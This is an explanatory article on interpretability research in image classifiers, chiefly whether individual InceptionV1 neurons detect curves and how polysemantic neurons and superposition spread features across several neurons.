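# Do single neurons in vision models detect curves, and how often is a feature spread across several neurons?

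## What neurons and features are, and how they can fail to match

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. Training adjusts the numerical weights between the layers until the labels are correct, and nobody decides in advance what a neuron in the middle of the stack should respond to. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, ask whether such a neuron represents something a person could name, like an edge, a curve or a dog's ear.

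*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves near one orientation. Other neurons in the same network respond to both cats and cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) reports curve features that no single neuron represents. People disagree about such findings partly because they use the words "neuron", "feature" and "detect" loosely.

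### A neuron in a convolutional network

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The model sorts images of 224 by 224 pixels into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one by one.

The network is convolutional, which means that a neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position of a grid laid over the image. At each position it takes the outputs of the previous layer within a small window, multiplies them by its weights, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. The sum then passes through the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values alone:

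$$a(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{q,c} w_{q,c}\, h_c(p+q)\Big)$$

Here $h_c(p+q)$ is the output of neuron $c$ in the previous layer at offset $q$ from position $p$, the $w_{q,c}$ are the weights, $b$ is the bias, and $a(p)$ is the neuron's activation at position $p$. A neuron that just missed its threshold and a neuron that the image strongly inhibited both output zero, so Cammarata and colleagues often looked at the value before the ReLU.

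The most important layer for curves is mixed3b (some sources write 3b). Like the other Inception layers, it has four branches that process the same input in parallel. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), three branches end in convolutions with 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 windows, and the fourth has a pooling step (which keeps the largest value in each small window) followed by a 1×1 convolution. The network then stacks the four outputs into one list of channels. In mixed3b the branches produce 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, 480 in all, on a 28 by 28 grid, so a single image produces 376,320 activations in this layer.

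Mixed3b has either 480 or 376,320 neurons, depending on the convention. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on the same network, uses "neuron" only for one channel at one position, which gives 376,320. The later work on curves counts a whole channel as one neuron because its weights are the same at every position, which gives 480.

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation at one position, and it grows with depth. Calculated from the filter sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues give, the field is 7 pixels wide after the first convolution, then 11, 19 and 27 after the next pooling and convolution steps, up to 59 in the layer before mixed3b and up to 91 in mixed3b itself. A neuron in mixed3b can respond to an arc or a small circle, but hardly to a whole car. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) puts the preferred radius of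 the mixed3b curve neurons at around 60 pixels. A full circle of that radius is wider than the field, so these neurons only ever receive part of one.

### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve of a given orientation. The word is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions. They wrote with one in mind, roughly a property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large model, but warned against settling on any of them too early. Olah and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any function that turns the input into a single number, and reserve "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. By their definition every neuron is a feature, but how many are meaningful is an open question.

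A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If the activations at some position are $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the weights are $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the value of the direction there is $d_1a_1 + \dots + d_na_n$. In mixed3b, a direction is a list of 480 weights, and a single neuron is a direction with only one nonzero weight. If we picture the activations at a position as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, a direction is an arrow that can point along an axis or between axes.

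In a layer without an activation function, the axes would not be special. One could rotate them, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have exactly the same model with different "neurons". The ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call the result a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

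A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature, and polysemantic if it responds to two or more unrelated features. A feature is distributed if several neurons are needed together to represent it. Polysemantic neurons and distributed features are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. The invented activations below show this in a layer of just two neurons, A and B.

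| Situation | Input | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neuron, no distributed feature | curve | 1 | 0 |
| | car front | 1 | 0 |
| | grass | 0 | 1 |
| Distributed feature, no polysemantic neuron | curve at 0° | 1 | 0 |
| | curve at 45° | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| | curve at 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Both | curve | 2 | 1 |
| | car front | 1 | 2 |

Suppose curves and car fronts both excite neuron A and leave neuron B at zero. Then A is polysemantic, but each feature uses only one neuron. A later layer that receives A = 1 cannot distinguish a curve from a car front. A real polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues label 4e:55, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. These responses alone don't show whether other neurons help distinguish the three.

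Suppose instead that A responds only to curves around 0° and B only to curves around 90°, so both neurons are monosemantic. A curve at 45° excites each of them to 0.7. A slightly flawed curve at 0° might also excite A to 0.7, so identifying the 45° curve requires both activations. The direction with weights 0.7 and 0.7 combines them to detect that curve. Its value is about 1 for the 45° curve and 0.7 for curves at 0° and 90°, so it peaks at 45°, where neither neuron peaks.

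If neurons A and B have activations of (2, 1) for a curve and (1, 2) for a car front, both neurons are polysemantic and both features are distributed. The features can still be separated, because the direction 2A − B gives 3 for the curve and 0 for the car front, and 2B − A gives the reverse. If both inputs appear together and their activations add up to (3, 3), each direction still gives 3. This works because there are as many neurons as features. With more features than neurons, the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition, and not all the features can be separated this cleanly.

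The term "distributed representation" is much older than this debate and has a broader meaning. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes two ideas within it, composition and superposition, which differ in how they generalize and in what a later layer can compute from them with a weighted sum. Evidence that a representation is distributed in the broad sense is therefore not by itself evidence of superposition.

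### Three tools for examining a neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network, record the neuron's activations, and look at the image patches that produced them, which are called dataset examples. Many published figures show only the patches with the highest activations, which can mislead because a neuron may respond strongly to one thing and weakly to something unrelated. Cammarata and colleagues instead drew images at random from every part of the activation range, including strongly negative values before the ReLU. Even then, an activation is one number for a whole patch, so you can't tell from it which part of the patch mattered. Many of the images that most strongly activate one of their curve neurons show clocks, so someone who saw only the images might mistake it for a clock detector.

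Feature visualization avoids this problem by making the image from scratch. The method starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so *Feature Visualization* presents the method as a way to separate causes from things that merely accompany them. Without further constraints, the procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but resembles no photograph. Practitioners therefore penalize such noise, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random between steps. They can also use a learned model of natural images to make the result realistic, but then it becomes unclear which parts of the picture came from the network and which from that model.

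The method's other weakness is that it normally produces one extreme example, whereas a dataset shows a full range. The same article gives the example of a neuron in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b. A single optimized image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the procedure produced several images at once, with a term that favored differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur.

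A tuning curve, the third tool, comes from visual neuroscience. The experimenter varies one property of the stimulus in steps and plots the neuron's activation against it. For curve neurons the obvious property is orientation, which *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) gives as an example of a "tuning dimension", an attribute of the stimulus that changes the activation as it varies. The stimuli can be photographs that the experimenter rotates, or drawings. Drawings allow far more control, which let Cammarata and colleagues set radius, color and fill as well as orientation. They also plotted several neurons together, sometimes with the orientation axis bent into a circle, so that any range of orientations that no neuron responds to shows up as a gap. But a tuning curve only covers the property the experimenter varied, so a neuron that peaks at one curve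 orientation could also fire for car fronts without the plot showing it.

### What "this neuron detects curves" can mean

Cammarata and colleagues suspected that people who disagree about whether a neuron detects something are sometimes defending different claims. They separated causality, generality, purity and the claim that the curve neurons form a family. For the question of how neurons and features match up, it helps to cut the sentence "this neuron detects curves" slightly differently, into four readings:

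- *It fires for curves.* Tuning curves and drawn stimuli test this directly. Causality and generality both belong here: the curve itself has to raise the activation, rather than something that tends to come with curves, and it should do so over a wide range of radii, colors and textures.
- *It fires only for curves.* This is purity, or monosemanticity. At high activations it is fairly easy to check, since one can look at the images. Weak activations are harder, and the claim is never entirely safe: Olah and colleagues grant that their own evidence leaves room for some rare second stimulus.
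- *It is the only neuron that fires for them.* No test of one neuron in isolation can establish this. The family claim even points the other way, because if the neurons jointly cover all orientations with overlapping responses, a curve between two preferred orientations will excite more than one of them.
- *The network uses it as a curve signal.* A neuron might track curves perfectly while later layers give it no weight. To test for use one has to follow the weights forward to the neuron's clients, the later neurons that rely on it, and see whether they have something to do with curves, as a circle detector does.

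In the two-neuron layer, a neuron can satisfy one of these readings and fail another. A neuron with activations of 2 for curves and 1 for car fronts does not fire only for curves, but the network could still use it as part of a curve signal by subtracting the other neuron. A neuron that fires only for curves around 0° is pure, but it does not represent the 45° curve on its own. So a good result on one reading is little evidence for the others, and someone could accept every measurement in *Curve Detectors* and still dispute what the neurons are.

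There are three main views on how neurons relate to features. Olah and colleagues hold that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, but that a single neuron can be such a direction, and curve neurons are a prime example. Elhage and colleagues emphasize directions that share neurons, so one neuron may take part in several features and one feature may be spread across several neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that curves of all orientations form one continuous representation, a closed loop in the space of activations, and that each curve neuron responds to only part of that loop.

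## The case that single neurons detect curves

Nearly everyone who studies image classifiers accepts that the first convolutional layer contains Gabor filters, which are small striped filters that respond to edges at one orientation. Researchers are far more skeptical of neurons that seem to detect eyes or cars. Cammarata and colleagues chose to study curves because they are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw by computer. The neurons that respond to curves are also in mixed3b, a layer close enough to the input that a researcher can trace the weights back to the pixels. They hoped that anyone who still disagreed could at least identify which step of the argument was wrong.

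InceptionV1's training does not directly reward neurons for detecting curves. "Curve Detectors" argues that ten neurons in the model's mixed3b layer nevertheless detect them, and that these neurons barely react to changes in brightness, texture or color.

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues sketched seven arguments that single neurons detect curves. Four concern the neurons' responses to optimized images, dataset examples, drawn curves and rotated photographs. The other three concern weights: how earlier neurons build a curve detector, how later neurons use its output, and whether hand-written weights can do the same job. *Curve Detectors* covered the responses later that year, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) covered the weights. Together the arguments are meant to support four claims: curves cause the neurons to fire (causality), many different curves do so (generality),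 nothing unrelated does (purity), and the neurons together cover all orientations (family).

### Causality

Most of the detailed experiments were on one neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in mixed3b), because some took a lot of manual work. Cammarata and colleagues expected the main ideas to apply to the other nine neurons.

In *Curve Detectors*, feature visualization of the curve neurons produced a curve every time, even with an added term that favored differences between the images. If a neuron responded about equally to curves and to something else, the other thing should have appeared at least occasionally. The paper treats the result as evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire, and not just that the two are correlated.

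In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed how this inference can go wrong. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimized images. The circuit passes on the original neuron's output for photographs and a different neuron's output for optimized images. Feature visualization might then show a donut for a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs. Adding such circuits across the whole last layer lowered the network's top-1 accuracy (how often its highest-scoring label is correct) only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

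Nobody suspects that a circuit like this sits in front of 3b:379, but Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They optimized images to activate neurons in the last layer, where each neuron stands for one class, and compared the activations those images produced in earlier layers with the activations from photographs. Although an optimized image and photographs of its class activate the same output neuron, their activations in the first two thirds of the layers were about as dissimilar as those of photographs from two unrelated classes.

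Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well you can predict a neuron's activation on a new image from the images that produce its highest and lowest activations. If you always guess the midpoint between those two activations, you are never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting from the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

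The test of the unmodified network used last-layer neurons, so it doesn't directly tell us about curve neurons. We might expect a better result for 3b:379, because an optimized image passes through only a few layers to reach it and has fewer opportunities to take a different route, but the test didn't measure this. The theorem applies to 3b:379, and Cammarata and colleagues had made a similar point, that a neuron could respond weakly to a second stimulus that never appears in its optimized images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore hypotheses rather than confirm them, and only in combination with other methods. By that standard, the optimized curves are a good reason to suspect that 3b:379 is a curve detector, but other experiments have to confirm it.

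One such experiment uses real photographs. Each neuron in mixed3a, the layer below, contributes roughly its activation times the connecting weight to the value of 3b:379 before the ReLU. Cammarata and colleagues calculated these contributions for individual photographs, a procedure called attribution, and then used feature visualization to turn them into pictures. For photographs that strongly excited 3b:379, the pictures showed the curves in the photographs. This addresses the worry that 3b:379 is really a clock detector, because the arc in a clock image drives the activation. The pictures have the weaknesses of feature visualization, but the contributions come from ordinary images.

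### Generality

Cammarata and colleagues used drawn curves to test how general the neurons' responses were, following earlier experiments on curve-selective cells in animals. They varied the curves' orientation and curvature (the inverse of the radius) and plotted the activation for each combination on a heat map.

The best drawings excited 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average activation on the dataset, and they resembled the neuron's optimized image in orientation and curvature. That average comes mostly from patches with no clear curve, so the result shows that a plain drawn arc can excite the neuron far more than a typical patch does, even though the network never trained on such drawings. Whether drawings work better than the best photographs can't be determined from this comparison.

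The heat maps also show that "one type of curve" covers a band of orientations and a wide range of radii for each neuron. The band widens as the curve gets tighter, because a tight arc turns through more directions, and a full circle contains all of them. This makes the responsive region on the heat map roughly triangular. The neurons also respond partially to straight edges, the limiting case of a curve with infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations. Color and whether the shape was filled in made little difference.

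Roundness itself must contribute to the response of 3b:379, beyond the orientation of a shape's parts. Because the neuron also responds to edges, it might have been responding to any shape with roughly the right orientation. An experiment tested this with angles made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either line matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly where the angle as a whole came closest to that curve. The corner was then rounded in stages until the angle became an arc, and the maximum activation increased at every stage. If only the orientation of the parts mattered, there would be no reason for the activation to keep rising.

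The neurons' tolerance for different curves is less smooth than this summary suggests. The heat maps contain thin streaks where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature moves the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues describe the neurons as fragile, and they found the same problem in Gabor-like neurons as early as the second layer. They varied only two properties of the drawings, and they expected that someone free to change every pixel could find worse cases. So "responds to a wide variety of curves" describes the general pattern over many drawings, but doesn't predict the activation for any particular drawing with much precision.

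### Purity

Purity is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because it is about everything the neuron does *not* respond to. Cammarata and colleagues began with how often 3b:379 fires. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires in just 11% of cases across the dataset. When it does fire, the activation is usually small, and larger activations become exponentially rarer. Images sampled from different parts of this range show a gradual transition:

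| Value before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves similar to the neuron's optimized image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly rotated |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation |

A curve-detecting neuron with an unrelated second function should also respond strongly to some images without curves. To check for this more systematically, Nick Cammarata labeled over 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The team had drawn equal numbers of images at random from activation bins 100 units wide, so that the rare strong activations were well represented. He sorted the images into four groups: curves near the preferred orientation that crossed most of the image, imperfect curves with at least one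 significant defect, opposing curves more than 45° from the preferred orientation, and unrelated images with no curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and the images that produced strong activations reliably contained curves.

But strong activations are very rare. Weighting each bin by how often ImageNet images fall into it made the strong activations too infrequent to see on the plot. Most of 3b:379's activations were weak, and most of the images that activated it weakly were labeled neither "curve" nor "imperfect curve". Most of the images that did count as curves also appeared to lie in the region where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. A critic could say that the neuron usually fires for things that aren't curves and rarely fires strongly for curves.

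The paper attributes much of this to the weighting. Weak activations are so common that a single mislabeled image in a weak bin represents a huge number of ImageNet images. If clear curves make up a tiny fraction of those images, even a low rate of labeling errors can produce more falsely labeled curves than real ones. The paper therefore omits a precision-recall curve, the usual way to report how many of a detector's hits are correct and how many targets it finds.

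They used a different measure, the contribution to expected value. The expected value of a neuron is its average activation over the dataset, and one can ask how much of that average comes from each group of images. If $p(x)$ is how often the activation $x$ occurs and $P(k \mid x)$ is the fraction of images at that activation with label $k$, the share of group $k$ is

$$s_k = \frac{\int_0^\infty x\, p(x)\, P(k \mid x)\, dx}{\int_0^\infty x\, p(x)\, dx}$$

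The factor $x$ weights each image by how strongly it excites the neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on 890 out of 1,000 images, 10 on another 100, and 150 on the last 10. The weak activations add up to 1,000 and the strong ones to 1,500, so the strong ones supply 60% of the neuron's total output even though they are only 9% of the times it fires. This weighting seems reasonable if later layers take weighted sums of the output, because a weak activation then has little effect on them. If anything, it undercounts strong activations, since pooling steps keep only the largest value in each window.

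Curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the expected value of 3b:379's output. Cammarata and colleagues consider this figure conservative and consistent with a curve detector. The other 45% comes from images that a person did not label as curves of the right orientation, so the interpretation depends heavily on what those images are.

Attribution showed subtle curves in many of the images where the labeler had seen none. Cammarata had reported a visual aftereffect from looking at hundreds of curves, which made it hard to tell whether a faint curve was really there. "Curve Detectors" suggests that 3b:379 may be better than people at spotting such curves. That could be right, but the evidence is partly circular. Many of the inputs to 3b:379 are themselves small curve and line detectors, so a picture built from its inputs will tend to contain curves even when a person would see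 only texture. The labels also come from a single person, who co-wrote the paper, and a second labeler could have helped separate missed curves from misfires. The case for purity is strong at high activations and much weaker at low ones, where almost half of the output might come from.

The optimized images also show that "responds only to curves" slightly oversimplifies what these neurons do. The images contain short lines perpendicular to the arc, an effect Cammarata and colleagues call combing. These lines aren't part of the curve, but they make the neuron fire more. The researchers offer several possible explanations without choosing between them. Curves in modern photographs often come with perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. Combing might help later layers detect fur. Or it might be a side effect of how the network builds the detector. Perpendicular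 lines inhibit earlier edge detectors, and exciting a curve neuron with such lines may be a simple way to get a similar effect with the opposite sign. Curve neurons in other models show the same pattern, including models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The additional preference is weak and doesn't amount to a second, unrelated feature.

Even with good tuning data, someone could mislabel neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, as an impure curve detector. On drawn curves, it responds to those facing upward, with confusing secondary responses at two other angles. In dataset examples, it responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed from an angle. A circular rim looks like an ellipse from that angle, so a tilted circle plausibly explains all the responses. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that 4a:406 is better thought of as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and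 they cite it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

A less likely possibility is that 3b:379 detects some object that happens to look like a curve. Its receptive field is too small for most objects, and it responds strongly to many kinds of objects with the same arc. Still, the choice of stimuli produced both the apparent impurity in 4a:406 and its resolution.

### Family

A curve's orientation spans a full 360° because an arc that bulges upward bulges downward after half a turn, whereas a straight line looks the same. To test whether the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, researchers took dataset images that excited one neuron, rotated them step by step, and recorded the activations of all ten. Each neuron's tuning curve had a single, roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next one started.

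Ten neurons spread around a circle are 36° apart on average. Neuron 3b:379 tends to be near its threshold when a curve is about 45° from its preferred orientation, so neighboring neurons should respond to overlapping ranges of orientations. This overlap allows Fel and colleagues to interpret the same neurons as parts of one continuous loop.

Radial tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against orientation on a circle, allow a comparison with the layers that lead up to mixed3b. Two layers earlier, conv2d2 already has small curve detectors, but they also respond weakly to curves rotated 180° from the ones they prefer. These weaker responses are called echoes. An arc and the same arc rotated by 180° have the same tangent at their midpoints and differ only in which way they bend, so an echo suggests that the neuron still partly responds to the tangent alone. Curve neurons in mixed3a also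 have echoes, but those in mixed3b do not. This supports purity as well as family, because the mixed3b neurons respond specifically to the direction of the bend.

The same plots are evidence against the claim that the family covers all orientations. The circle for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where none of the ten neurons responds strongly. The authors partly explain these gaps by double curve neurons, which respond to curves at two orientations. Gorton (2024) later looked for the missing curve features with sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. If calling the ten neurons a "family" means that they jointly represent every orientation well, the claim is not quite true, even on the original authors' data.

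Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, and they show examples from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These are all convolutional networks from 2016 or earlier, and Olah and colleagues describe their comparison across models as anecdotal. The comparison makes it unlikely that curve neurons are an accident of one training run. It doesn't show how purely the neurons in the other models respond to curves, since none of those models was studied for months as InceptionV1 was.

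### Evidence from the weights

The arguments so far consider only how the neuron responds to images. The remaining three look inside the network. If we can tell from the weights why 3b:379 responds to curves, stimuli that nobody thought to test are less of a concern, because the weights would also have to implement any second function.

The curve neurons get most of their input from line detectors and smaller, simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each pair of neurons, with one weight for each position in the window. Neighboring positions are 8 pixels apart in the image, so the grid lets a curve neuron combine small pieces of curve from different places. When the small detector has the same orientation as the large one, the positive weights form an arc. A small curve excites the large detector if it lies along that arc, where it is tangent to the larger curve,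 and has little or negative effect elsewhere.

Small curves with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. They would share a tangent with the larger curve but bend the wrong way, so this inhibition plausibly explains why the echoes disappear in mixed3b. It also fits how 3b:379 responds to photographs, where opposing curves produce the most negative values. If a small detector is slightly rotated relative to the large one, the positive weights are often stronger toward one end of the arc. This is expected, because the tangent turns along the arc and a rotated piece fits one end better.

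We can picture an arc as a series of short bent segments. The large detector adds up evidence for each segment in its proper place and subtracts evidence for segments that bend the other way. A straight line has some of the right tangents but not the right bends, so the detector responds only partially. An angle matches the arc along one of its two lines. The responses to drawings are roughly what we would expect from this algorithm.

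The evidence from the weights has two limitations. First, the small and large detectors are not connected directly, because an intermediate step compresses the channels of mixed3a into a smaller number. Olah and colleagues got the 5×5 grids by multiplying the weights of the two steps together, which ignores a ReLU between them. Second, they saw no sign of another cause of firing, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, which could add up to a response that is not visible in any individual weight. The weights therefore make a large second function unlikely but do not rule out a small one, and the experiments on photographs supported roughly the same conclusion.

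The pattern of weights also rotates from one curve neuron to the next. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

Here $x$ is an image patch, $f(x)$ is the list of activations of the ten curve neurons at its center, and $g$ is a rotation by 36°, a tenth of a full turn. Rotating the patch by this amount should move every activation one place along the list. For the neurons in InceptionV1, this is only approximately true. Where it holds, understanding one detector makes the other nine much easier to understand, and the same template explains both the tuning curves and the weights.

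The published example uses four curve neurons 90° apart, which the authors say they chose for their clean weights and even spacing. They warn that some families have missing members or a neuron wired slightly differently from the rest. The diagrams therefore show how regular the weights can be, and typical weights may be less regular.

For a more convincing test, the same group trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. If curve detectors are a natural part of solving the task, they should appear among those copies. Curve detectors did appear in the layer corresponding to mixed3b, along with boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur. The rotation is not evidence, since the architecture forced it, but nothing in the architecture forced the copied feature to be a curve. The model's classification accuracy was very poor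 because nobody had tuned it, so the result is best taken as a successful qualitative prediction.

Another argument is that later neurons combine curve neurons as one would expect if those neurons detect curves. In mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, some neurons respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. A circle detector, for instance, receives excitation from curve neurons positioned around a ring, each with the orientation that a circle has at that point. Other neurons detect "evolutes", shapes in which the curves face away from the middle. In earlier layers, smaller curve detectors are combined in the same way to detect smaller circles.

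To argue that the network uses curve neurons as curve signals, *Zoom In* relies on their weights to later layers. This is better evidence than a tuning curve because it concerns what happens to the neurons' output. The weights show that the circle detectors receive the curve signal, but not how much the final classification depends on it. A stronger test would be to remove a neuron and see what goes wrong. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes such a test for a different kind of neuron. When the team removed a detector for right-facing animal heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

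The last argument comes from a curve detector that researchers wrote themselves. According to Olah, they reimplemented hundreds of neurons across five layers, using a small Python program to fill in the weights. They set these weights from their understanding of the algorithm instead of copying them from the trained network. Gabor filters feed line detectors, line detectors feed small-curve detectors, and both line and small-curve detectors feed the final curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, which would be too many to choose by hand if the rotated copies did not share the same template.

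*Curve Circuits* finds that the hand-written neurons and the natural ones have similar activations on drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written version is less robust to changes in color and texture, so it leaves out some of what the trained network does. But it still shows that the proposed algorithm can detect curves, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of some diagrams. The comparison can't show that the natural neurons respond only to curves, because it used drawn curves. If those neurons also responded weakly to something else in photographs, the two sets of activations would still match.

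### A comparison with cells in monkey visual cortex

Most of the experiments above come from one group of researchers, who studied one network with tools they had largely developed themselves. Neuroscientists at the University of Washington investigated a similar question in AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) treated AlexNet's neurons as if they were cells in an animal's brain, to find out whether any behaved like cells in V4, an area in the middle of the primate visual system where many cells respond to the curvature of an object's outline.

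Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet 51 simple white shapes on a black background, each at up to eight rotations, making 362 images. Earlier experimenters had used the same shapes to study V4 cells in macaques. Pospisil and colleagues recorded 22,096 units, but this total includes most neurons more than once, for example before and after the ReLU. AlexNet has 10,568 distinct neurons.

For each unit, they fitted a model with a preferred curvature and a preferred position around the shape. A point on the outline with curvature $c$ at angle $\theta$ from the center contributes according to

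$$\exp\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu_\theta)^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_\theta$ are the preferred curvature and angle, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_\theta$ determine how quickly the response falls off. For example, a neuron might prefer a sharp point at the upper left or a shallow dent at the top. The correlation $r$ between the predicted and actual responses to the 362 shapes measures the fit.

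The fit was good for many AlexNet neurons. Several had correlations above 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the best V4 cell. In most layers, the median was somewhat higher than the raw median for the 109 V4 cells, but that comparison favors the network because its responses contain no noise and brain recordings do. After a correction for noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer, though the V4 and network values still covered much the same range.

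Two controls make this result persuasive. When the authors shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the model was not flexible enough to fit arbitrary responses. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of the units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the upper range of the trained network. Training on object labels therefore produced much of the selectivity for curvature, even though the labels did not include the locations of outlines.

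A V4 cell also keeps its preferences when a shape moves within its receptive field. Pospisil and colleagues measured this tolerance by moving the shapes and checking whether the same ones still produced the strongest responses. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had a median tolerance close to or above that of the 39 V4 cells with suitable recordings. The random network was much less tolerant, so the convolutional design alone was not enough to produce it.

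This independently supports the idea that individual neurons in a classifier can be selective for curvature. However, these neurons match those in mixed3b only loosely. Pospisil and colleagues looked for neurons that track a bend at a certain place on a whole object, and many of their best examples preferred sharp points or dents. The ten neurons in InceptionV1 respond to an arc of a certain orientation wherever it occurs, including inside an object. The study also selected neurons by how well they fitted, so it doesn't estimate how many are monosemantic.

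The study then examined the photographs that most activated the ten best-matching neurons in each of seven layers. In the middle layers, these often contained the expected outlines. One neuron responded to the rounded lower edges of light objects, particularly dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. Some responded to whole circles. In the last layers, the neurons seemed to respond to more than curvature. For the best-matching neurons in the final layer, the strongest photograph produced on average more than eight times the activation of the strongest drawn shape, presumably because texture, color and other cues also contributed.

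The correlations were most misleading for early neurons. The responses of one neuron in the second layer had a correlation of 0.78 with a model that preferred sharp points at the upper left, among the better matches in the network. But in photographs, the neuron responded to lines at one orientation, whether or not they were part of an outline. It matched the model because the shapes with a sharp upper-left point were also the ones with long edges at that orientation.

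## The case that neurons mix features

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues rejected the explanation that it detects one feature common to all three, because feature visualization produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If the neuron responded to some subtle shared property, the optimized images should have exaggerated that property, and there would be no reason for whiskers to appear. A single feature did explain another neuron, 4a:406, whose odd responses to drawn curves made sense once Cammarata and colleagues thought of tilted circles.

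Feature visualization has the same weaknesses here as it does for curve neurons. But showing that a neuron is polysemantic takes less evidence than showing that it is pure, because it is enough to find two clear, unrelated kinds of stimulus that activate it.

A neuron counts as polysemantic only if the stimuli it responds to are unrelated. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either left or right, combining the outputs of earlier neurons that detect each direction separately. Olah and colleagues don't count these as polysemantic, since both cases are dog heads. One might group the cat faces with the cat legs for a similar reason, but the car fronts are much harder to relate to either.

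Researchers had noticed such neurons before. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to Nguyen and colleagues (2016), who described "multifaceted" neurons and included an example with unrelated stimuli in their supplementary material. Hinton had discussed the possibility as early as 1981, and neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Such neurons are a serious problem for anyone who wants to understand a network from its weights, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between features, and nobody can interpret them one at a time.

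### A car feature among dog detectors

Olah and colleagues found a circuit in InceptionV1 that mixes features the network had already separated. One neuron in mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, is a clean car detector that combines wheels in the lower part of its field with car windows in the upper part. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. This counts against the idea that polysemantic neurons are just a failure to separate features during training.

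Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons for more important tasks. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so it helps the model to use many neurons for dog features. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, the same neurons can carry both signals, and a later layer can still separate them.

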